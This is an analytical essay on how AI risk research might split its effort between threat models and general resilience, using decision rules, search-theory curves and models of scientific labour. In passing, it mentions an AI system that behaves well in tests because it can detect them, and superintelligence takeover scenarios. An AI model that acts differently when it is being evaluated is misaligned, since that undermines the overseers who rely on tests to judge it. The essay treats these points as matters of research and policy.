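Digital minds raise a different problem, because nobody knows what would make an AI system conscious. Companies have a commercial reason to build companions that seem to have feelings, and another to train their systems to deny having any. If AI systems did deserve political rights, giving one vote to each copy would hand most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

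MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many of these challenges aren't really about AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution weren't about steam engines. An expert on neural networks may know nothing about space law, where they expected major new agreements by around 2027. They think a "single-issue voter on AI" is probably making a mistake. But they don't weight the challenges, so a funder who accepts the whole list still has to decide how much to spend on each.

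### Everyday failures and gradual collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued for breadth partly by pointing to the safety work that engineers already do. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted input that makes a classifier fail. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk belonged to the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating AI safety with preventing extinction shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and gives people who doubt the extinction forecasts a reason to resist safety measures.

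The count is weak evidence about how a field should divide its effort. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search in November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk at length. They acknowledge both limits and say research on existential risk should continue. The number of papers on a problem also doesn't measure how much harm the problem could do.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) draws practical proposals from the review, including a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. People who will never agree on the odds of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. She expects such measures to develop as AI does, much as early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules. The comparison is less convincing for an AI takeover, because people had decades to learn from plane crashes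 but might not get a second chance after a takeover.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also disputes the assumption that an existential catastrophe must be sudden. She contrasts a *decisive* risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large effect.

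Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated media have destroyed much of the public's trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and insecure household devices have given attackers a way into larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because people no longer believe what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Better grid protection might have stopped the attack, but the blackout does so much damage because of the problems that came before it.

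The story is plausible up to a terrible global crisis, but the step from there to permanent collapse is weaker. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how fast a crisis can spread, but most of the systems it disrupted recovered. She leaves it to later research to find the critical thresholds and develop methods for calculating how smaller risks combine. Her argument gives a field good reason to study how harms interact, but not yet a way to tell how close society is to those thresholds.

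### Dilution, endless lists and equal shares

A small field that needs critical mass can't spread itself evenly over MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten headings. Dafoe's metropolis offers a partial answer, since many of the extra people would come from outside the field. Recruiting an expert on submarines takes nobody away from alignment, because she was never going to work on it, but the grant that pays her could have paid an alignment researcher.

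In response to the claim that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding, Kasirzadeh agrees that focus has value but thinks it does harm when it crowds out complementary research or erodes public trust. She adds that visible short-term benefits can build support for work on existential risk. That may be so, but she gives no example, and officials who had fixed the visible problems might equally decide that they had dealt with AI safety.

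It is also hard to say where a list of risks should stop. Dafoe didn't want the field to "blindly fund and work on every problem in social science and computer science". MacAskill and Moorhouse set a minimum by defining a grand challenge as a development where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the difference between painless extinction and the best that civilisation could achieve. This threshold would exclude many problems if anyone could measure it, but nobody can, and the people who judge whether a problem qualifies will often be the people who work on it. A budget is a more practical limit. A field can keep adding problems to the list if it ranks them and funds them in order until the money runs out.

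Listing problems side by side tends to obscure their relative importance. A challenge that could change the value of the future by 20 per cent is two hundred times larger than one that could change it by 0.1 per cent, but both qualify for MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. They discuss takeover only briefly because other writers have covered it well, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that takeover matters less.

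Kasirzadeh invites a similar misunderstanding when she asks for "equal attention" to how social risks compound into existential ones. If she means half of all research, she would have to show that work on accumulative risk could prevent about as much harm as work on decisive risk, but she argues only that there is no inherent reason to think accumulative risk less plausible. Her request is much easier to accept if it means that a neglected question should be studied properly.

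Dafoe concedes that a portfolio makes it harder to choose priorities. Someone who gives each subject a little weight, rather than ignoring most of them, must compare nuclear command systems with labour markets and alignment, and hardly anyone knows all three well. He also says that the best division of effort depends on what one believes about the problem. A reader who was nearly certain of a sudden superintelligence could therefore accept his reasoning and still devote nine tenths of the effort to that scenario, though Dafoe would disagree with her certainty.

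## The case for preparing for shared weaknesses

A portfolio still begins with a list of dangers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse had to end theirs with a category for dangers nobody has thought of yet. People who start from vulnerability ask what makes a society easy to hurt and try to repair that first. For example, a second road out of a town would help in both a flood and a fire, so residents can see its value without knowing which will come next.

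### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied this idea to human extinction. They thought existential risk researchers spent too much time on single events violent enough to kill everyone, such as a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption. Past civilisations often declined slowly, from several causes at once, and a small shock could destroy one that was already weak. They called this a "boring apocalypse" and suspected it was more likely than a sudden, violent one.

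They borrow the three terms that disaster specialists use and multiply them:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, halving the vulnerability halves the risk, even if nobody can reduce the hazard. If ten hazards depend on the same weakness, fixing it reduces all ten risks. There are no units for a civilisation's vulnerability, though, so the formula is useful mainly as a reminder to consider all three terms.

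Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, which affects whether law and policy can do anything about them. No law can remove people's need for food and air. Other weaknesses come from omission, such as the lack of food sources that would survive a volcanic winter. Still others come from negligence, such as running centralised power grids of similar design, which a solar flare could knock out, or growing the same few staple crops everywhere, which one engineered disease could destroy.

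Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, although its warning systems can give false alarms. It accepts some risk of accidental war to strengthen deterrence. Intelligence agencies also leave flaws in important software unreported to exploit them later. Anyone who wants to repair these weaknesses has to persuade the people who chose to leave them in place.

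### Against looking for one fatal hazard

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a similar complaint about the whole field's methods. They argued that most texts on existential risk focus on a few hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and asteroids, and assess whether each one could kill everyone. They would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time.

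One example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying doesn't look like a global catastrophe in itself, but it could hide a good deal of warming. If a nuclear war then destroyed the equipment, the particles would fall out of the air and the hidden warming would arrive within a short time. A researcher who studied the two hazards separately would underestimate both.

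Cremer and Kemp also think that the search for a complete route to extinction favours the dangers people know least about. Climate scientists have data that limit what they can plausibly claim, while someone writing about an AI system that nobody has built can imagine each missing step, so the story looks more complete. This bias is worth correcting, but a field that funded only well-documented dangers would fall into the loop Schelling described, in which an unstudied contingency seems improbable and therefore stays unstudied. Cremer and Kemp don't propose such a restriction. They want research on hazards to continue and accept that some speculation is unavoidable.

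They suggest that the field neglects exposure because many of its members assume that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does, so trying to avoid them would be largely pointless. They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. The town could similarly reduce its exposure by refusing to permit new houses beside the river.

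They add the danger of the response itself to the three terms in the formula. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity and size of the disaster. Causation may partly run the other way, since a government whose relief effort is going badly has more reason to use emergency powers.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that this kind of assessment is harder, but they expect it to be more accurate. A council that has learned how its grid, clinic and roads could fail together still has to decide what to buy.

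### Planning without a favourite scenario

Military planners have faced a version of this problem. In the 1990s the Pentagon sized American forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea. Analysts wrote a standard version of each war that fixed the enemy, the amount of warning and the list of allies. A force that won the standard version could still lose a real war if the enemy attacked a week earlier or a neighbouring country closed its airfields.

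Paul Davis, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, was a leading advocate of an alternative called *capabilities-based planning*. Planners who use it begin with the jobs that forces may have to do, such as getting troops into a defended region. They test several packages of forces under varying distances, warning times, enemy strengths and access to bases, and note where each package begins to fail. They then compare what it would cost to fix the failures and choose a mix they can afford.

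In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Davis (2002) recommends portfolio methods for these trade-offs. He includes a budget in his definition of capabilities-based planning because planners without one could ask for every capability they can think of. The Department of Defense had adopted the approach by the time Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003) described it in a RAND brief.

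Capabilities-based planning still requires planners to consider threats, despite its name. An analyst can't tell whether a force could stop an invasion without assuming something about the invader. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) attributes the trouble with the older analysis more to its reliance on individual scenarios than to its use of threats.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making*, which uses computers to test strategies against a large number of possible futures. Analysts start with a strategy and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas conventional planners first agree on the most likely future and then look for the best strategy.

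To test the town's plan for a second road, an engineer could start by listing what she doesn't know, such as how much rain will fall, how dry the ridge will be, which way the wind will blow and how many people will own cars. She builds a model that estimates how many people would escape, runs it for several thousand combinations of these conditions, and looks for what the bad results have in common. Suppose the second road works in most runs but fails in nearly every run with a fire and an east wind. She checks the map and sees that both roads leave town through the same wooded valley.

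The council can now move the new road or clear the trees, and the engineer can run the test again. If some failures are too expensive to remove, the council has to ask how likely they are. It then only has to estimate the chance of a fire in an east wind, which is much easier than estimating the chance of every possible disaster. But the model contains only the uncertainties somebody put into it, so if the engineer never thought of earthquakes, none of her several thousand futures will include one.

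This kind of planning appeals to people who work on AI because forecasts in their field have been poor. AI researchers give different survey answers depending on how a question is worded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, predictions for one set of yes-or-no questions about AI had an average error score of 0.207, where a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who answered "50 per cent" to everything would score 0.25.

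Scenario planners in AI usually pick a few uncertain features of the future and combine them. The economist Anton Korinek varied the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. His three scenarios were AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty years, and business as usual. The AI company Anthropic has distinguished three levels of difficulty for the alignment problem. Combining the two lists gives nine scenarios, and people's preferences can depend on the combination. Someone who would normally prefer AGI to arrive later might prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy.

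The number of combinations soon becomes too large to examine each one. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked whether European competition law would still work under different courses of AI development. Their features produced 486 combinations, so they mostly examined one feature at a time. Kyle Kilian and colleagues used fourteen features, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers.

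This makes the problem manageable, but it depends again on expert judgement, which scenario planners wanted to rely on less. The clusters could still be more reliable than the forecasts, because experts who disagree about when developments will happen may agree about which ones go together. With fourteen features, however, the experts would need to agree about 91 pairs.

### Three rules and three answers

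A planner who has settled on her scenarios still needs a rule for choosing between strategies. Suppose she has three scenarios and knows how much loss each strategy would avert in each.

| Strategy | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| General | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the specialised strategy has an expected value of 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 58. The mixed strategy scores 54 and the general one 50, so a planner who maximises expected value would choose the specialised strategy.

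Another planner might try to keep her largest possible regret as small as she can. Regret is how much less her strategy averts than the best strategy for that scenario would have. The specialised strategy has no regret in A, but it averts 40 less than the general one in B and C. The general strategy averts 40 less than the specialised one in A. The mixed strategy's largest regret is only 30, also in A, so this planner chooses it. A planner who cares only about the worst result chooses the general strategy, because it always averts at least 50, whereas the mixed strategy can avert as little as 30 and the specialised one as little as 10.

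All three have done their sums correctly. They disagree about the rule, and each rule has a weakness.

The expected-value rule's choice depends on the 0.6 probability given to A. If we change that probability but keep B three times as likely as C, the specialised strategy has the highest expected value only when A's probability is above about 0.54. The mixed strategy is best between one third and about 0.54, and the general strategy is best below one third. Two planners could therefore follow the same rule and choose opposite strategies because they disagree about how likely A is.

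Critics doubt that anybody has good enough probabilities to use this rule for AI. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Cremer and Kemp add that enormous stakes can outweigh any probability, however small, as in Bostrom's argument that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. They suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some threshold of plausibility, though setting the threshold would also require a judgement about probability.

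A stranger problem with the regret rule is that removing a strategy the planner has already rejected can reverse her ranking of the others. Suppose the specialised strategy turns out to be illegal. The best available result in A is now 60, so the general strategy's largest regret drops to 10, while the mixed strategy's is 20, in C. The planner who preferred mixed to general now prefers general to mixed, although neither strategy has changed.

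The worst-case rule takes no account of probability, so a planner following it would choose the general strategy even if B and C each had one chance in a million. The choice also depends on what the planner counts. If A would cause a loss of 1,000 and the other scenarios 60 each, A is the worst case under every strategy. The remaining loss from A is 910 after specialised preparation and 950 after general preparation, so a planner who wants the smallest remaining loss in the worst case should specialise. People who fear extinction and people who favour general resilience can therefore both say they are planning for the worst.

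Refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid the problem either. Choosing the general strategy is what an expected-value planner would do if she gave A less than one chance in three, and it is reasonable to ask whether that seems right. But the critics have a point when a recommendation depends on whether a guess is 0.5 or 0.6. In that case, reporting the range of probabilities over which each strategy wins seems better than reporting a single winner.

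### Resilience when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that don't depend on settling who is right about AI. They think AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. Others expect an uncontrollable superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect evidence to end the argument soon. They therefore recommend *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and prefer policies that help, or at least do no damage, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

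The clearest example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a fake message to steal a password. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, restricting access to dangerous biological materials hinders a terrorist whether he took advice from a chatbot or a textbook.

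Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and expect people on both sides of the debate to accept three of them. These three cover protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and practical measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes open release of AI models and competition between regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. This approach relies on their own view of AI being right. Open release would also be hard to reverse, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

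Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Hardened infrastructure is harder for any attacker to damage, and they argue that a system would have to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The second argument is less convincing for a system like the one in Cotra's story, which behaves well in tests because it can detect them. They reply that deception is an engineering problem and that developers can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour. If they are wrong, their policies are less robust than they seem.

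The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) followed the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action. It estimates that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, restricting the best models gains a few months, and society is safer afterward only if somebody has used that time to fix its weaknesses. The paper points out that people dealt with earlier internet attacks through better software and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. It acknowledges that this was not painless, since for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites.

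Narayanan and Kapoor also ask why governments have done so little to build resilience. They answer that it takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and the American government is bad at all three, whereas the president can restrict a few companies with one order. This is candid, but it weakens their case. A fair comparison would be between the restrictions governments would really impose and the resilience they would really build, and by this account the resilience might arrive late and underfunded.

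### People who can adapt

In a related argument, Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of research on AI governance comes from researchers learning the subject, getting to know one another and earning the trust of people in power, rather than from their written answers. They can use all of this on a problem that nobody foresaw. For technical work on AI safety, he thought the written product mattered more but still accounted for less than half of the value.

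Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of control. But in 1945 and 1946 success depended on Soviet intentions, espionage, the rules of the United Nations and the temperaments of a few officials. The most serious American plan needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, changed it and argued for it badly. No plan written in 1913 could have allowed for all that. Dafoe expected any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead to fail in the same way, although he thought people would learn a lot from trying.

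The 80 per cent figure is one person's estimate, made while Dafoe was running a research centre of this kind. But other crises also suggest that it helps if experts already know each other. Chatham House notes that when the WannaCry malware spread around the world in 2017, technical experts in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy. Such contacts take time to build. *Radical Optionality* makes this point about AI and concludes that governments can't wait for the most powerful systems to appear before developing the institutions to deal with them.

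Skilled people also matter when prevention fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries. There was no attacker, but *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* treats the failure as a preview of a possible AI crisis and criticizes most discussion of AI governance for still focusing on prevention. Hospital staff who have practised working without computers can do so whatever the cause of the outage.

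### When the general plan doesn't fit

Sometimes, though, people need a particular tool that general competence can't replace. Dafoe himself gives vaccine research as a case where the value lies mainly in the product. A country full of excellent epidemiologists still needs the vaccine. A city in the path of an asteroid needs a way to deflect it, even if its emergency services are good.

Liu and colleagues accept that reducing vulnerability would achieve almost nothing against a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. The only defence against that is not to run the experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares would put superintelligence in the same class, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not. Planners who focus on vulnerability therefore still have to address the argument about threat models, because whether their approach works depends partly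 on whether people could survive the initial disaster.

A plan can also be less general than planners think. Several governments wrote pandemic plans around influenza and expected them to fit other diseases. The town's second road has a similar limitation. It helps with disasters that people can drive away from, but if a tanker overturns and releases poison gas, they may be safer indoors with the windows shut. If someone contaminates the reservoir, residents need clean water more than a way out. The council will notice these gaps only if somebody works through particular disasters, so it needs threat models to test its general plan even if it didn't start from a threat model.

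The longer a tool takes to make, the less a general plan can leave until later. The council could buy bottled water the day after the reservoir went bad, provided it had kept some money and a few people who knew whom to call. But it would have to decide to raise the embankment years in advance, when it still didn't know whether the next disaster would be a flood.

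## How the best division of effort depends on returns

Whether a council in that position should concentrate on the river or spread out depends a good deal on returns to effort, meaning how much risk each further unit of work removes. The town can keep hiring embankment engineers if the fiftieth reduces risk as much as the first. But if the fiftieth adds little to the work of the others, the town should probably have hired a firefighter earlier.

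### A model with falling returns

Suppose the town fears a flood, a fire and a tanker accident. Each danger has a weight, w, equal to its expected loss. We can scale the weights to add up to 1 and give the flood 0.6, the fire 0.3 and the tanker accident 0.1. The council has 100 person-years of work to divide among them. Spending x person-years on a danger removes this share of its expected loss:

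1 − exp(−x/c)

Here exp(−x/c) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x/c. The larger the constant c, the more slowly returns diminish as more work goes into a danger. If c is 30, the first 30 person-years remove 63 per cent of the loss, the next 30 remove 63 per cent of what remains, and so on. If c is 300, the whole budget of 100 person-years removes only 28 per cent of the loss, but the last person-year does nearly three quarters as much good as the first.

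The same curve appears in search theory, which grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. Another hour of flying over the same stretch of sea helps only if the earlier hours missed the submarine. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) thought the curve fairly realistic for many military uses but said it had definite drawbacks elsewhere. Applying it to disaster prevention is a guess, made because the curve is convenient to work with.

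One more person-year on a danger removes roughly this much loss, which economists call its marginal value:

(w/c) × exp(−x/c)

If another year of work on the fire would prevent more loss than the final year assigned to the flood, the council should move somebody from the flood to the fire. It should keep moving people until no move helps. At that point, work has the same marginal value on every danger that receives any, and a first year of work on any other danger would be worth no more.

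This tells the council when to start work on the fire. Suppose it puts its whole budget, B, into the flood. Another year on the flood is then worth (0.6/c) × exp(−B/c), and the first year on the fire would be worth 0.3/c. The two are equal when

B = c × ln(0.6/0.3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In general the threshold is c × ln(w₁/w₂), with w₁ the larger weight. Below it, all the work belongs on the flood.

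With c at 30, the threshold is about 21 person-years. The council then adds to both flood and fire until it has assigned about 87, with 54 on the flood and 33 on the fire. The tanker accident then becomes worth some work, and the council splits the last 13 person-years equally among all three, which brings the totals to about 58 on the flood, 37 on the fire and 4 on the tanker accident. With c at 300, the threshold is 208 person-years, more than twice what the council has, so it should put everything into the flood.

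The table gives the share of the total loss that each division averts. "Reversed" means that the council had its weights backwards, and the correct weights were 0.6 for the tanker accident and 0.1 for the flood.

| Division of 100 person-years | c = 30 | c = 30, weights reversed | c = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the flood | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 58 flood, 37 fire, 4 tanker | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
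| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

### Small fields, growing fields and bad guesses

A town with only twenty person-years should spend them all on the flood even when c is 30. Ignoring fire is reasonable with that budget, but it would not be if the budget grew fivefold. As the budget grows further, the flood still gets 21 person-years more than the fire and 54 more than the tanker accident. With 1,000 person-years, the best division is about 358 for the flood, 337 for the fire and 304 for the tanker accident. The flood started with six times the weight of the tanker accident, but by then the town has removed nearly all the loss from both.

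This drift toward equal shares depends on the curve. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses a different one. He argues that when we have very little idea how hard a problem is (it might take ten person-years or ten thousand), the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the work, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. On that curve the council should divide its effort in proportion to the weights, 60, 30 and 10, whatever its budget. It should also start on every danger at once, because the curve makes the first few hours of work on anything enormously valuable. I doubt many researchers would agree that their first few hours on a project are worth that much.

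Work can also reduce some dangers more readily than others. Suppose c is 300 for the flood but 30 for the other two. The first year's work is now worth 0.002 on the flood, 0.01 on the fire and 0.0033 on the tanker accident. The best division gives about 51 person-years to the fire, 30 to the flood and 18 to the tanker accident, although the flood is twice as dangerous as the fire. A field that funds its threat models in order of how bad they are would get this division wrong.

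A planner who maximises expected value spreads her effort only where returns fall quickly, even if she is unsure which scenario is right. People often treat that uncertainty as reason enough to spread effort, and the reversed column seems to support them, but she would already have counted the chance of a reversal in her weights. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she has them backwards, her weights become more equal, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With c at 30, she then divides her effort into about 48, 32 and 20, but with c at 300, she still puts everything into the flood. Someone who wants to limit her regret or her worst result has a further reason to spread her effort, as the last section described.

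A planner who has no idea how hard her problems are, by contrast, has reason to spread her effort across them, if Cotton-Barratt is right that this uncertainty is why returns diminish.

### Thresholds and spillovers

On both curves the first year's work is the most useful, which may not be true of research. Suppose a team needs 40 person-years to train people and build instruments before it reduces any risk, and after that the curve with c at 30 applies. The division into 58, 37 and 4 now averts only 0.27 of the loss, because the people working on fire and tankers never finish setting up, while putting everything into the flood averts 0.52. With a budget of 200 person-years, however, the council can staff two teams, and working on both flood and fire averts 0.79, against 0.60 for the flood alone. A field that relies on the argument from critical mass should therefore say roughly how large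 it would have to be before starting a second team.

*Spillover*, the effect of work on one scenario on the risk from another, can change the best division of effort in surprising ways. If, on the simple curve with c at 30, every person-year of flood work also does as much against fire as half a person-year of fire work, through evacuation drills and better roads, the best division becomes about 86 for the flood, 2 for the fire and 12 for the tanker accident. This averts 0.83 of the loss. The council nearly stops separate work on fire and triples its work on tankers, which the flood work does not address. The budget alone would make the town seem concerned almost entirely with floods, although the flood work also protects against fire.

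Negative spillovers have the opposite effect, because a remedy that increases another danger must reduce the danger it targets by more to be worth adopting.

### Finding out which danger is real

The council could also spend some of its effort improving its weights, which it has so far treated as fixed. Suppose the three disasters would cause equal losses, exactly one will happen, and the weights are their probabilities. With c at 30, a council that knew which disaster was coming could spend all 100 person-years on it and avert 0.96 of the loss instead of 0.74. Finding out would be worth up to 59 person-years. With c at 300 it would be worth up to 44, so people who favour concentration have nearly as much reason to want this information as people who favour a portfolio.

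The council could not buy information that good. A survey that is often wrong would be worth much less, and one that arrives after the town has built the embankment would be worth nothing. The council will also learn some of what it needs to know only from people who have started work on a danger. The four person-years spent on tankers avert little loss directly, but they might reveal that the haulage company has been sending chlorine through the high street.

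The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out when it pays to keep two options open for this reason. In a model from Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, scientists have two rival theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If they divide, the community can later settle the question, provided that each theory has had enough people to give it a fair chance. It then gains a smaller amount, u₂, since some of the work went into the wrong theory. Let p be the chance that enough work on the true theory overcomes its problems. Dividing is better when

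p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and u₂ is half of u₁, the community should divide its effort as long as p is above 4 per cent. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, with u₂ still half of u₁, it should never divide its effort.

Learning isn't always worth much, though. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulated AI company that divides its computing power among making its models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. The regulator may have to commit to a rule before anyone knows how well safety research works. Among the rules Gan tested that keep these shares constant, the regulator lost little by committing early unless safety work also made models more capable. Committing early matters more in that case because the spillover changes what a rule costs, and so which rules the regulator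 can afford.

### Many researchers and no planner

No council assigns person-years in a research field, so we have to ask what its members would do by themselves. Suppose a hundred people are all working on the flood, with c at 30. The next recruit would avert 14 times as much loss by working on fire as by joining them, and nearly five times as much by working on tankers. To see that fire is the better choice, she only has to notice that everyone else is working on the flood, even if she doesn't think fire is the greater danger.

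Once the field has reached its best division of effort, an additional person is equally useful in any area. She can then choose according to her own talents, and someone who is slightly better at fire than at floods should spend her career on fire. Individuals can therefore specialise completely while the field diversifies.

Kitcher explained how a community of sensible people might fail to reach the best division of effort. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build toy models, and everyone agrees that the photographs give any one chemist a better chance. Each chemist therefore uses the photographs, and in Kitcher's story they still haven't solved the problem.

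Kitcher's curve is the same as the council's, with his k equal to 1/c. He assumed for simplicity that only one method can succeed. Suppose there are 100 chemists, c is 30, and with unlimited effort the photographs would succeed with probability 0.6 and the toy models with probability 0.3. The community does best with about 60 people on photographs and 40 on models, which gives it a 74 per cent chance of success. If all 100 use photographs, the chance is 58 per cent.

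Kitcher then supposed that the chemists cared only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method was equally likely to win it. A crowded method is now less attractive, since each chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. In the example, the chemists settle with 78 working on photographs and 22 on models, which gives the community a 71 per cent chance of success and most of the benefit it would get from a planner.

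Individual choices don't always produce a good division of effort. Kitcher also tried an S-shaped curve, on which a method has little chance of success until a critical mass of people use it. A single chemist who switches from the photographs to another method then gains nothing, so in a large community everyone may stay with the photographs. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the other method at once. A funder could do the same by paying for a full team, which seems a better use of its money than a small grant to one dissenter.

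Kitcher's prize also has no close counterpart in the study of disasters that have never happened. Nobody can award a prize for preventing a catastrophe that might not have occurred anyway. Researchers depend instead on employers and funders, who often favour the dominant threat model. If a popular topic brings more citations and more sympathetic reviewers, each researcher who joins makes it more attractive to the next, which is the opposite of the prize's effect.

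### Temporary disagreement

Communities can also converge too soon because they share results too well. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living there. His staining method showed the relevant species poorly. Most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and decades passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that they usually do.

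The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to illustrate his 2010 model, which *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) describes and tests. In the simplest version, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, though they don't know this. Each doctor uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, learns her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her opinion by the rules of probability. If they all switch to the old treatment, they stop learning about the new one.

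Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better treatment. In a well-connected group, one unlucky run of results could lead everyone to abandon the better treatment. In a sparse group, a few people didn't see those results and kept using it. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect, since stubborn people also carry on. But if a group has both sparse connections and stubborn people, it may never agree. Zollman therefore wanted disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends.

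Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with different settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Zollman had set the better treatment's success rate at 50.1 per cent and the other's at 50 per cent. When Rosenstock and colleagues made the difference a little larger, the benefit of sparse communication disappeared in many cases, and the sparse groups were just slower. The benefit remained only where learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal options. They call such models "how-potentially" stories, which draw attention to something that might happen in a real community.

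I don't think this makes the model irrelevant to new technologies, where fields are often small and data scarce. But it gives a funder no reason to stop researchers from talking to each other. A funder worried about a second Palmer can pay a separate team to keep working on the unpopular hypothesis for a fixed period and publish everything.

Kitcher's model is also fragile because it assumes that his chemists know how likely each method is to succeed at every level of staffing. He defended this as an idealisation of ordinary judgements, such as the sense that a topic has become crowded. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's model and a related one by Michael Strevens. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg describes an alternative that treats research approaches as points on a landscape, where height represents how much an approach would teach us. Scientists start without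 a map and learn the terrain by exploring it. Their position seems closer to that of people studying a technology that doesn't exist yet, and it makes the right division of effort harder to determine in advance.

### Working where action can still matter

The argument from leverage uses falling returns to favour work on a scenario that people think unlikely. If advanced AI arrives soon, only the people working now can do anything about it, whereas many more people will have worked on the problem if it arrives in fifty years. Because each extra year of work adds less as more is done, it should do more good in the early scenario, and this might outweigh that scenario's lower probability.

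Cotton-Barratt put numbers on it in 2015. He compared AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that, and multiplied three ratios, for which he used the median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They thought present work 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, since we can see more clearly what would help. And they expected the late scenario to receive 10 times as much work in total. The result is

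0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI would be about three times as valuable.

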